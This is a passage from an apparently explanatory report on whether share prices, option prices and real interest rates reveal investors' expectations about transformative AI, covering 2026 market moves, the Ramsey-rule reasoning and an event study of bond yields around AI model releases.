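The simple model also ignores what owners do with the money they save. Normally interest rates fall until firms want to borrow and invest it. Imas adds this to a second version of the model. Output still collapses in that version if interest rates can't fall far enough, because investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely because it would require almost complete automation, people who stop finding new things to buy, and governments that do nothing. He expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth rather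 than reverse it.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026), AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by lowering interest rates. Cowen's dismissal of the scenario therefore goes a little too far, but van Geelen and Shah's version requires policymakers to do nothing for more than a year.

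It is unclear whether the memo moved prices. Beckworth says only that markets "allegedly" responded and that the timing fits. Halperin takes the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. By a rough calculation, the memo could have moved prices without convincing many people. If investors raised their probability of a 38% fall by three percentage points, the market would drop by about 1%.

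But the memo contained a story and very little new information, so an investor who had already considered such a future had no reason to sell. Others may have sold because the idea was new to them, or because they expected other readers to sell. The similar timing doesn't show whether the memo caused the fall or the fall had already begun for other reasons. A better test would compare how shares in the companies van Geelen and Shah named moved in the hours after publication with how shares in similar companies they left out moved.

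The memo matters for interpreting share prices even if it didn't affect them. In its scenario, shares collapse because AI works extremely well, so a fall in share prices could mean that investors expect either less from AI or much more.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, CoreWeave rose 15%, SoftBank rose 2% and Nvidia fell 2%. These moves followed five days of news and comment about Astra as well as Jensen Huang's claim that it had achieved AGI.

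Huang's statement was weak evidence about AI because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that build it. When he made a similar claim in March, Nvidia's shares fell 0.3%. Roytburg concludes that investors either did not believe him or had already priced in AGI. They may instead have thought the AGI label would not affect Nvidia's sales.

CoreWeave is heavily in debt, which magnifies changes in its share price, so its jump could reflect only a small change in investors' expectations. Suppose a company owns data centres worth $100 billion and owes $80 billion, so its shares are worth $20 billion. If investors decide that the data centres are worth 3% more, the shares gain 15%. CoreWeave's investors had worried about its debt for months, so even slightly better prospects for OpenAI, an important customer, could have raised the share price a lot.

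Nvidia's fall may have had little to do with its own prospects. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to raise money when they want to buy a stock like CoreWeave. If so, the same trading moved both shares.

### The fall of October and November 2026

The largest recent move in AI shares was in autumn, when the semiconductor index fell 27% by mid-November. On 4 December, after a partial recovery, Nvidia was still worth around 40% less than in early October.

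Investors worried about AI companies' debts and about calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. After the midterm elections on 3 November, investors also feared stricter rules and slower permits for data centres.

The fall in AI shares over permit worries in election week allows a rough test of whether rising interest rates caused it. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls that week a natural experiment and finds that the sell-off had essentially no effect on Treasury yields. If yields hardly moved, a rise in the interest rate on safe bonds can't explain the fall, so investors must have lowered their profit forecasts or demanded more compensation for risk.

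Lower profit forecasts for AI suppliers don't imply longer timelines. A company that can't get permits buys fewer chips even if its models keep improving. People called for a slowdown partly because AI was advancing quickly. An investor who found the new models alarmingly capable might therefore sell chip shares, expecting governments to step in. Another might sell because they expected a slowdown to delay AGI. The fall in prices doesn't show which motive was more common.

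Some of the autumn's share price moves had nothing to do with AI. Nvidia gained $952 billion in market value on the day Huang returned, more than it had lost on the day of the DeepSeek crash. An event study that treated every move in Nvidia's shares that autumn as a reaction to AI news would largely measure how much investors value the company's chief executive.

### What option prices could show

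Option prices can show whether investors expect extreme outcomes. A call option with a strike price of 400 pays whatever the share is worth above 400 on a fixed date. Suppose an investor buys that option and sells another with a strike price of 410. The pair pays 10 if the share ends above 410 and nothing if it ends below 400. If the pair costs 0.50 when the share trades at 120, investors are paying for roughly a 5% chance that the price will more than triple.

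That 5% has the same weakness as a probability taken from a share price, because it partly reflects how much investors value a dollar in that future. It also doesn't show why the share might triple. Under the standard option-pricing model, with interest rates near zero, a share has about a 9% chance of doubling in two years if its yearly volatility is 50%, and about a 0.5% chance if its volatility is 20%. AI shares are volatile enough for options on large gains to be expensive even if nobody expects AGI.

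Options also expire too soon to reflect most timelines. Exchange-traded options on individual shares rarely run for more than about three years, so their prices could reflect AGI in 2028 but not in 2035. Put options, which pay out when prices fall, are also a poor measure of catastrophe risk, because they would be worthless if AI killed everyone and their sellers might be unable to pay in a severe enough collapse.

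No established estimate of the probability of transformative AI is based on option prices. Eisfeldt and colleagues used share returns, and Chow and colleagues used bond yields. Call options made up about two-thirds of Situational Awareness's reported holdings in September. This shows that one fund wanted to profit from large gains, but it doesn't show what the market thought, since somebody else sold the fund those options.

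### Why share prices are a poor guide to timelines

In an appendix to their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices. Share prices do depend on what investors expect of the 2040s, since the average wait for the payments that make up the stock market's value is 10 or 20 years by Halperin's estimate. But nobody knows in advance whether news of faster AI should raise or lower a share price.

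His objection that the leading AI companies are private is weaker now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, though OpenAI is still private and competition could hold down both companies' profits. Anthropic's shares fell 36% in six days, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are very unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the fall.

His point about interest rates is stronger. Suppose investors require a return of 8% and expect a company's profits to grow by 3% a year. Its shares are worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times next year's profit. Then suppose investors learn that AI will permanently make the whole economy grow 5 percentage points faster. If interest rates rise by the same amount, as Halperin's rule of thumb implies, the required return rises to 13%. If the company's profit growth also rises by 5 points, to 8%, its shares are still worth 20 times next year's profit.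 If competition holds its profit growth to 5%, its shares are worth 12.5 times next year's profit, a fall of more than a third.

Halperin told Roytburg that fear of extinction or AI-enabled cyberattacks could push investors out of shares and into Treasury bonds and gold. If investors were evenly split between expecting abundance and disaster, the market could look much like one in which nobody expects anything unusual.

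A reader of the appendix objected that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth without AGI, and suggested comparing AI shares with other shares. Eisfeldt and colleagues did something close to this. The comparison removes influences that affect all shares equally, including much of the effect of interest rates. But if transformative AI would raise profits across the whole economy, the comparison would remove part of that effect too. A wide gap between the two groups of shares could also come from ten years of strong chip sales as easily as from AGI.

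## Why would fast AI growth or extinction risk raise real interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think long-term real interest rates are a better guide to AI timelines than share prices, because rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them rich soon or to kill them. In either case, people would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

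The argument first appeared in the January 2023 essay. Later that year, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, with evidence from many countries. The latest version, from June 2026, keeps the same theory, according to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (first released in 2025).

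### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Suppose a household spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, a rise of 30%. An extra dollar will matter less to it next year because it will already be spending more. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, a dollar next year is worth 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 cents, to the household today, so it would lend a dollar only if it got back at least $1.30. Ordinary impatience of 1% a year raises that to about $1.31, a real interest rate of about 31%.

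If banks offered loans at 3%, this household would want to borrow against next year's income to spend more now. Its neighbours would want to do the same, but they can't all borrow because every borrower needs a lender. The interest rate therefore rises until people are content to live on what the economy produces this year. Economists call this preference for steady spending "consumption smoothing".

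Extinction risk affects the same decision. Suppose incomes are flat but people see a 10% chance that humanity will die out within a year. A repayment due in a year then has only a 90% chance of being worth anything, so lenders want at least 1 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.11, for each dollar they lend. Rates can rise this way without panic or reckless borrowing, because savers care less about money they may not live to spend.

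### The formula

Lenders are content when the dollar they give up today is worth as much to them as the repayment they expect:

value of a dollar today = (1 + *r*) × discount for impatience × chance of survival × expected value of a dollar next year

Here *r* is the real interest rate. Anything that makes the other terms on the right smaller has to make *r* larger. When the numbers are small, the multiplication turns into a sum:

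*r* = ρ + *x* + γ*g* − ½γ²σ²

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Impatience, the yearly preference for spending now | Raises it |
| *x* | Yearly probability of human extinction | Raises it by the same amount |
| γ*g* | Risk aversion (γ) times expected growth in consumption per person (*g*) | Raises it |
| ½γ²σ² | Precautionary saving, where σ measures how uncertain growth is | Lowers it |

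Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, a 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 2% less to them. If consumption grows by *g* over the next year, a dollar next year is worth about γ*g* less than a dollar today, so lenders want about γ*g* more interest.

The last term lowers the interest rate because a dollar gains more value when consumption falls than it loses when consumption rises by the same proportion. Suppose consumption is equally likely to rise by 10% or fall by 9.1%, two changes that would cancel out if one followed the other. With γ at 1, a dollar will be worth 0.91 times its present value if consumption rises and 1.10 times if it falls. The average is slightly above 1, so uncertainty makes people a little keener to save, and the interest rate falls by about half a point. With γ at 2, it falls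 by almost two points.

Without extinction and uncertainty, this is the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics. Chow and colleagues fold extinction risk into the impatience term.

Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to the real interest rate, which corresponds to γ = 1. Using that value and impatience of 1%, Chow and colleagues calculated that the real rate would rise from 3% to 31% if growth rose from 2% to 30%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the historical data they collected.

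The table applies the formula with other values of γ. It keeps impatience at 1% and ignores uncertainty.

| Scenario | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Growth of 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| Growth of 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| Growth of 2%, extinction risk of 10% a year | 12% | 13% | 15% |

Economists disagree about γ and, according to Chow and colleagues, usually choose values equivalent to between 0.5 and 5. The choice matters a lot for 5% growth but hardly at all for 30% growth, which implies an unprecedented interest rate even when γ is 0.5. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that 5% growth would be "astounding" but hard to detect in interest rates. Long-term rates had already risen by three or four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation.

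The formula also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people whose saving sets the interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth accelerates.

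### Extinction and lesser disasters

Only a catastrophe that leaves nobody to spend the money raises interest rates in this way. Suppose people see a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that halves everyone's consumption. Survivors would need money more, so people would want safe bonds that still paid out. With γ at 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much to survivors, so the expected value of next year's dollar would rise by 1% and the interest rate would fall by one point. With γ at 2, a dollar would be worth four times as much to them, and the rate would fall by about three points. By contrast, a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by one point. If investors thought the two disasters equally likely and γ were 1, the effects would cancel and the rate would not change.

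Forecasts of AI risk often combine extinction with disempowerment. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Extinction would make a bond worthless, but people who had lost control of their future might still want the bond's payments.

The effect is also modest if the extinction risk is spread over a long period. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would add roughly 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. A 10% chance within three years would add about 3.5 points to the three-year rate.

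Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence linking extinction risk to interest rates, so they rely on studies of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. People in another Malawian study invested more in farming and livestock after learning that they were likely to live longer than they had thought. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

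These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less. They don't show how large the effect on interest rates would be, because one person's lower saving doesn't change market rates. Expecting extinction might reduce saving more than expecting only one's own death, since people who expect to die often still save for their children.

The evidence from the Cold War is weaker. Chow and colleagues' January 2023 essay reports that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but their follow-up paper links higher perceived risk to more saving in American surveys. Either way, most people thinking about nuclear war expected some survivors, and in that case the formula predicts more saving.

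### Firms' demand for capital

Interest rates also depend on how much firms want to borrow. If AI lets a company earn 15% a year on a new data centre, it gains by borrowing at any rate below that. As more companies do the same, they compete for the available savings and push the rate up. Halperin cited Meta's bond issue of about $27 billion as an example, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a high credit rating. He thinks borrowing by AI companies is probably already raising interest rates.

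Halperin agreed with his interviewer that the two effects reinforce each other, but they depend on different beliefs. Consumption smoothing depends on the wealth people expect to have, and firms' borrowing depends on what they expect to earn. Companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres would push up interest rates during construction even if the data centres later stood empty. Real rates could therefore rise because of a construction boom in an economy that nobody expects to grow at 30%.

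Firms' demand for capital can also fall. Andrews and Farboodi point to research showing that when firms can't undo an investment, good news about future productivity may lead them to delay investing. They then borrow less today, which lowers interest rates.

Households may also have a reason to build up wealth before AI arrives. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth at that point. He finds that interest rates rise substantially before transformative AI exists, even under moderate assumptions about how much wealth affects these shares.

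### How much a possible AI boom would move a 30-year bond

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain about what will happen. In practice they can only estimate probabilities, and bond yields respond to those much less than one might expect.

Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, and nothing before then. If transformative AI never arrives and the real interest rate stays at 2%, the bond is worth $55.21 today. If transformative AI arrives in year 10 and the short rate (the rate on one-year loans) is 20% from then on, the bond is worth $2.14 today, which is $100 discounted at 20% for 20 years and at 2% for 10 years. Investors who were certain of this second future would pay only $2.14, for a yield of 13.7%.

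Investors who give transformative AI a 20% chance will pay 0.8 × 55.21 + 0.2 × 2.14, or $44.59, for $100 in 30 years. That price gives a yield of 2.73% a year, less than three-quarters of a point higher than if they gave it no chance. A 50% chance raises the yield only to 4.25%.

| Chance of transformative AI in year 10 | Price of the bond | Yield | Average of the two yields, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
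| 0% | $55.21 | 2.00% | 2.0% |
| 5% | $52.55 | 2.17% | 2.6% |
| 20% | $44.59 | 2.73% | 4.3% |
| 50% | $28.67 | 4.25% | 7.8% |
| 80% | $12.75 | 7.11% | 11.3% |
| 100% | $2.14 | 13.67% | 13.7% |

The yield is far lower than the average in the last column because investors average the bond's discounted values, not the interest rates. In the 20% case, $44.17 of the $44.59 price comes from the ordinary future. The bond is almost worthless in the AI future, so a 20% chance of that future can lower the price by at most 20%. Spread over 30 years, a loss of that size adds little to the yearly yield.

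For the same reason, the size of the AI boom hardly affects the yield. If the short rate jumped to 40% instead of 20%, the yield at a 20% chance of a boom would be 2.76%. It would also be 2.76% if there were instead a 20% chance that humanity died out in year 10, leaving nobody to collect the $100. A 30-year yield can therefore indicate how likely investors think a drastic event is, but it gives almost no information about what that event would be. Andrews and Farboodi reach the same result in their model, where extinction and unlimited abundance have identical effects on bond prices.

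The example assumes that transformative AI arrives in year 10 or never. If it had not arrived by then, someone with short timelines would normally still expect it later. If the yearly chance were constant and added up to 50% over the first ten years, the 30-year yield would be just over 7%, compared with 4.25% in the table. The yield also depends on the bond's length. A 10-year bond in the table's example would yield 2% whatever the probability, because it matures just as rates start to rise.

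In their January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues made a more detailed calculation of this kind using the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Real interest rates in the model were substantially higher than actual rates.

Calculations like these need an estimate of the yield without AI, which nobody can observe. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% at the end of March 2026. In the example, that would mean a 20% chance of transformative AI if the rate without AI is 2%, and no chance if it is 2.75%.

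### Do real interest rates rise with expected growth?

The formula predicts the level of interest rates poorly. With γ at 2, impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and modest uncertainty, it gives a real rate of nearly 5%. Gollier's *Term Structures of Discount Rates* puts the observed US rate at about 1% over a century of strong growth, a mismatch that economists call the risk-free rate puzzle. Gollier notes that the theory can fit that figure only if people care less about smoothing their consumption than a γ of 1 would imply. Whether rates move when growth expectations change matters more for AI timelines.

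Chow and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper. They used inflation-linked bonds to measure 10-year real rates in 14 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. For a larger but noisier sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' 10-year inflation predictions from ordinary government bond yields. In both samples, they also subtracted an estimate of government default risk. They then compared the rates with forecasters' expectations for growth over the next ten years.

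The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth in consumption or GDP.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between one survey and the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
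| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The results for inflation-linked bonds use 183 to 418 observations, and those for ordinary bonds use 890 to 2,036. All the figures are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes most, because errors in measuring the level of a country's real rate affect them less. The 12 figures from those comparisons average 0.53.

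Each percentage point of expected growth goes with about 0.53 points on the real interest rate, roughly half of what Halperin's rule of thumb predicts. Noise in the growth forecasts may explain some of the gap, since it tends to make estimates like these too small. Even at 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only 1.6 points, which could easily come from something else.

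Because the data are unreliable in crises, Chow and colleagues left out cases where forecasters changed their expected growth by more than half a percentage point between surveys, or where the real rate moved by more than three points. The results have the same direction when those cases are included. The main estimates therefore come from small revisions to growth forecasts, while transformative AI would require a revision of nearly 30 points. Growth expectations also explain at most 10% of the changes in real rates.

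Growth expectations and interest rates move together in the data, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. The 2023 paper describes the link as causal, but its test of causation, which was to use announcements of new patents as news about future growth, was unfinished in that version.

Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. If one takes this relationship "far too seriously", as they put it, the US 10-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British rate of −0.2% would predict 0.7%. This evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the US data begin in 1999, so by 2022 they covered barely more than one full 20-year period, and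 data points for neighbouring years measure mostly the same growth.

### Studies that found a weak link

Other economists have found little connection between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi list five such studies, including one by Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues with data going back to 1311. They attribute the different results to these studies' use of short-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

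Chow and colleagues think the other studies measure real rates badly. Researchers without data on inflation-linked bonds usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation, which goes wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US inflation was 3.7% and this method would have forecast about the same for the following year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default, which is probably why estimates of real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars.

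Short-term rates pose a different problem because central banks raise them to slow the economy. When a central bank pushes the real rate above its natural level, growth falls for a year or two, so high rates and slow growth appear together. Over a decade or more, wages and prices adjust, and higher expected growth raises real rates as usual. A study that mixes short and long horizons could easily find no relationship between expected growth and real rates.

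These objections are reasonable, but the better data cover only a few decades. Real rates fell during most of those years, and Obstfeld lists slower productivity growth as only one of several likely causes, along with population changes, companies' market power and strong demand for safe assets. An ageing population, for example, can lower both growth and interest rates even if neither affects the other. Comparing changes over a few years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

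### What low interest rates can rule out

When Chow and colleagues published their essay, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over 2022 and had been below zero in March of that year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond that yielded −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded from these low rates that investors saw little chance of explosive growth or extinction in the next 30 to 50 years, and that they were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under 10 years.

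This left Chow and colleagues with two explanations, that transformative AI is a long way off or that investors are badly wrong. Someone who believed the second could bet on higher real rates. A philanthropist could also borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety before rates rose. Chow and colleagues described their argument as only one of several models that people should consider.

Real interest rates of around 2% are much stronger evidence against the view that explosive growth is both close and nearly certain than against a small chance of it. If investors believed it was close and nearly certain, the 30-year real rate would be well above 10%. In the bond example, a 5% chance of transformative AI in year 10 adds only 0.17 percentage points to the yield, which is less than bond yields often move in a month.

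Low rates are also compatible with transformative AI that arrives after the bond matures, or with highly capable AI that raises growth only to 3.5%, as economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected in the rapid scenario. Chow and colleagues measured a rise in real rates of about half a point per point of growth, so growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would add about half a point. Investors might also expect both faster growth, which would raise rates, and a greater risk of a disaster with survivors, which would lower them.

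## What happens to bond yields when new AI models are released?

If a new AI model makes investors think that fast growth or extinction is more likely, long-term real yields should rise around its release. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this rise and found that yields fell. They first published the result in July 2025 and have since changed the sample and the method.

### Dates and windows

The paper's July 2026 version covers flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard. The sample starts with ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and ends with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It has 31 models but only 30 release dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

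Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each date to 15 trading days after it, about three weeks on either side, and then repeated this with 30 trading days on either side. A wide window captures the effects of leaks before a release and delayed reactions after it, but it also captures everything else that moves yields in those weeks.

On average, long-term Treasury yields fell, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. TIPS yields fell as well, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

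A fall of this size could still be chance. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, they would typically end the 30 trading days of the shorter window about 33 basis points (6 × √30) higher or lower than they started. Averaging over 30 separate windows reduces this to about 6 basis points, or about 8.5 for the longer window. An average fall of 10 basis points is larger than either figure, but not by much.

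### The placebo test

To estimate how often luck would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi picked random trading days, as many in each year as there were real releases, and calculated how yields changed around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of these random sets in which yields rose or fell at least as much as they did around the real releases. A small p-value means luck is an unlikely explanation, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

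The test assumes that companies could just as easily have released their models on any other day of the year. But companies may rush out a model in response to a competitor's, so Andrews and Farboodi added a test that keeps the real release dates and shifts the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This matches each release with yields from another time. The added test needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

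They applied both tests to 12 yields, covering seven Treasury maturities and five TIPS maturities. Running 12 unrelated tests gives a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. That chance is smaller here because yields of different maturities move together, but Andrews and Farboodi still corrected for it by comparing the largest fall among the 12 yields with the largest fall in each fake set. The table shows the corrected p-values.

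| Releases | Fake dates, 15 days | Fake dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 around which the AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 around which the AGI forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only one of the four results is significant at the usual level, and neither of the 30-day results is. Andrews and Farboodi add that anyone who wants a single p-value for both windows should double the smaller one, which raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is therefore only suggestive.

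### Releases that brought AGI closer

The evidence is stronger for releases that made AI progress look faster. Andrews and Farboodi identified these releases using the Metaculus question about the first general AI system. They compared the median forecast date 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

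Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases, and no change around the other 13 is significant. That doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since a smaller group gives noisier results. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared a ranking of the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved with a ranking by how far yields moved. Over 15 days, yields tended to fall more when the AGI date moved earlier by more. The correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the corrected p-value for all 12 yields was 0.003. Over 30 days, the correlations dropped to 0.25 or less and the p-value rose to 0.441.

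This makes the result harder to explain for anyone who expects fast AI progress to raise interest rates. If yields had fallen because new models were disappointing, they should have fallen around the releases that pushed back the expected date of AGI.

Yields also didn't rise around those 13 releases, though they should have if bad news about AI had the opposite effect of good news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 were not really bad news. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the 17. This only weakly supports their suggestion, because the probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023 and has had little room to rise. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups comes from releases in 2022 and 2023.

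### What the fall would mean for growth

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the consumption-smoothing formula to estimate how investors' beliefs changed when yields fell. The real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for 11 to 20 years ahead fell by an average of about 0.098 percentage points per release. Under the formula, this could mean that investors lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by the same amount. With a risk aversion of 2, it could also mean that they lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Greater uncertainty about growth could lower rates too, but that effect would be larger at longer horizons, and Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of this.

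They doubt these numbers themselves. Multiplied by 30 releases, the figures imply that investors cut expected growth by 1.47 points a year, more than half of the 2.5% growth that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast. Alternatively, they imply that investors cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. Unless investors raised their estimates between releases, they must have started with a probability at least that high, and 2.93% a year compounds to about 59% over 30 years. Few people would say bond investors believed that. The totals are probably also too high, because the averages don't correct for overlapping windows and multiplying them counts many market moves more than once.

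The model also unrealistically assumes that the whole country acts as one household and that people can insure themselves against every risk, including losing their jobs to AI. Without those assumptions, yields can fall while expected growth rises, for example if most of the gains go to rich people who save them.

Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to TIPS around model releases, although the result is only marginally significant. A change in the probability of extinction or unlimited abundance wouldn't explain this, because either outcome would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so their prices should move by the same proportion. The result suggests that part of the fall in Treasury yields comes from lower expected inflation in the long run.

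Share prices did not show a similar pattern. Apart from brief periods early in the windows, the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved about as much around releases as around the fake dates, whichever way the Metaculus forecast moved. It would be odd for AI news to move Treasury bonds but not Nvidia's shares. However, the test could easily miss an effect on Nvidia. If its shares typically move 3% a day, chance alone would typically shift their average price change across 30 of the longer windows by about 4%.

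### Other news in the same weeks

The windows extend 30 trading days on either side of each release and overlap so much that every trading day in 2025 falls within at least one, and the average day falls within nearly four. This leaves no days in 2025 outside a window for comparison. Google and xAI released models on consecutive days in November 2025, so the two events have almost the same yield and Metaculus changes and together provide little more evidence than one event would.

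Andrews and Farboodi handle overlap between releases by estimating a typical effect for each day relative to a release. If a day comes three days after one release and ten days before another, they treat its yield change as the sum of the typical effect three days after a release and the typical effect ten days before one. They adopted this method from Björkegren (2026), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. It works fully only if every release has the same effect, and the split by Metaculus forecast contradicts that assumption. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the method is imperfect but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

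Yields also start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi think some investors may learn about a model early, because outsiders sometimes test it before the public can. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. That is too late to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks ahead, though rumours could start earlier. Something unrelated to AI could also have pushed yields down in those weeks.

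The clearest such coincidence is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude came out. Frightened investors bought Treasuries, which pushed yields down sharply. This date alone can't explain the whole result. To produce an average fall of 10 basis points across 30 releases, yields would have had to fall by three percentage points around it, many times more than they did. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped any single date, the results hardly changed. When they dropped some combinations of two or three dates, yields still fell around the 17 releases, but the fall was no longer statistically significant.

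Two other events affect the 2025 data. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in early April, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. AI shares crashed over DeepSeek's R1 on 27 January, three days before Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. R1 isn't in the main sample, so the method attributes any effect it had on bonds to Google's model and others released around that time.

To account for other news, Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, expected swings in share prices, and the tone of news coverage. They also drew the fake dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-term yields around the 17 releases remained significant in each case. It also appeared in each of three periods, although these contain only five, three and nine releases. These checks make it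 less likely that regular economic news produced the result, but they can't rule out one-off shocks such as a bank failure.

### The 2025 version and how others read it

The version that attracted most attention, by Andrews and Farboodi in September 2025, was less thorough. They studied only releases in 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the tariffs. They included DeepSeek as a fifth company, and only 15 dates had complete windows. They reported the median change in yields, which limits the influence of an unusual case like March 2023, and did not correct their p-values for the number of bonds tested. With the 15-day window, the p-value was 0.038 for 30-year Treasuries and 0.150 for 10-year Treasuries.

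That version also contained a result that Andrews and Farboodi said they had not expected. Yields moved about as much around releases as on random dates, and only the direction of the moves was unusual. If investors learned a lot about AI from releases, the moves should have been larger than usual.

The dates changed between versions. The 2025 version used the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the 2026 version uses the preview in September. The date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, a shift longer than a 30-day window. Both choices are defensible, but with so few events they could affect the result.

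The implied change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome also varied between versions of the paper. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) implied a fall of 0.132 percentage points per model release. The figure was 0.208 in the version from two months later and 0.098 in the July 2026 version.

Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious in their interpretation. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), their article for a general audience, concluded that bond investors were unconvinced that AI would bring widespread growth. In the 2026 version of the paper, they write that the data can't show whether investors raised or lowered their growth expectations.

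MIT Sloan's summary, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, mistakenly says that bond prices fell, when yields fell and prices therefore rose. Falling prices would have meant rising yields, which the theory predicts when investors expect faster growth. The article also quotes Farboodi as saying that the lack of large changes in short-term yields suggested investors expected AI's effects only after some years. That no longer fits the data, since the 2026 version of the paper finds the largest falls in TIPS yields at short maturities around the 17 releases.

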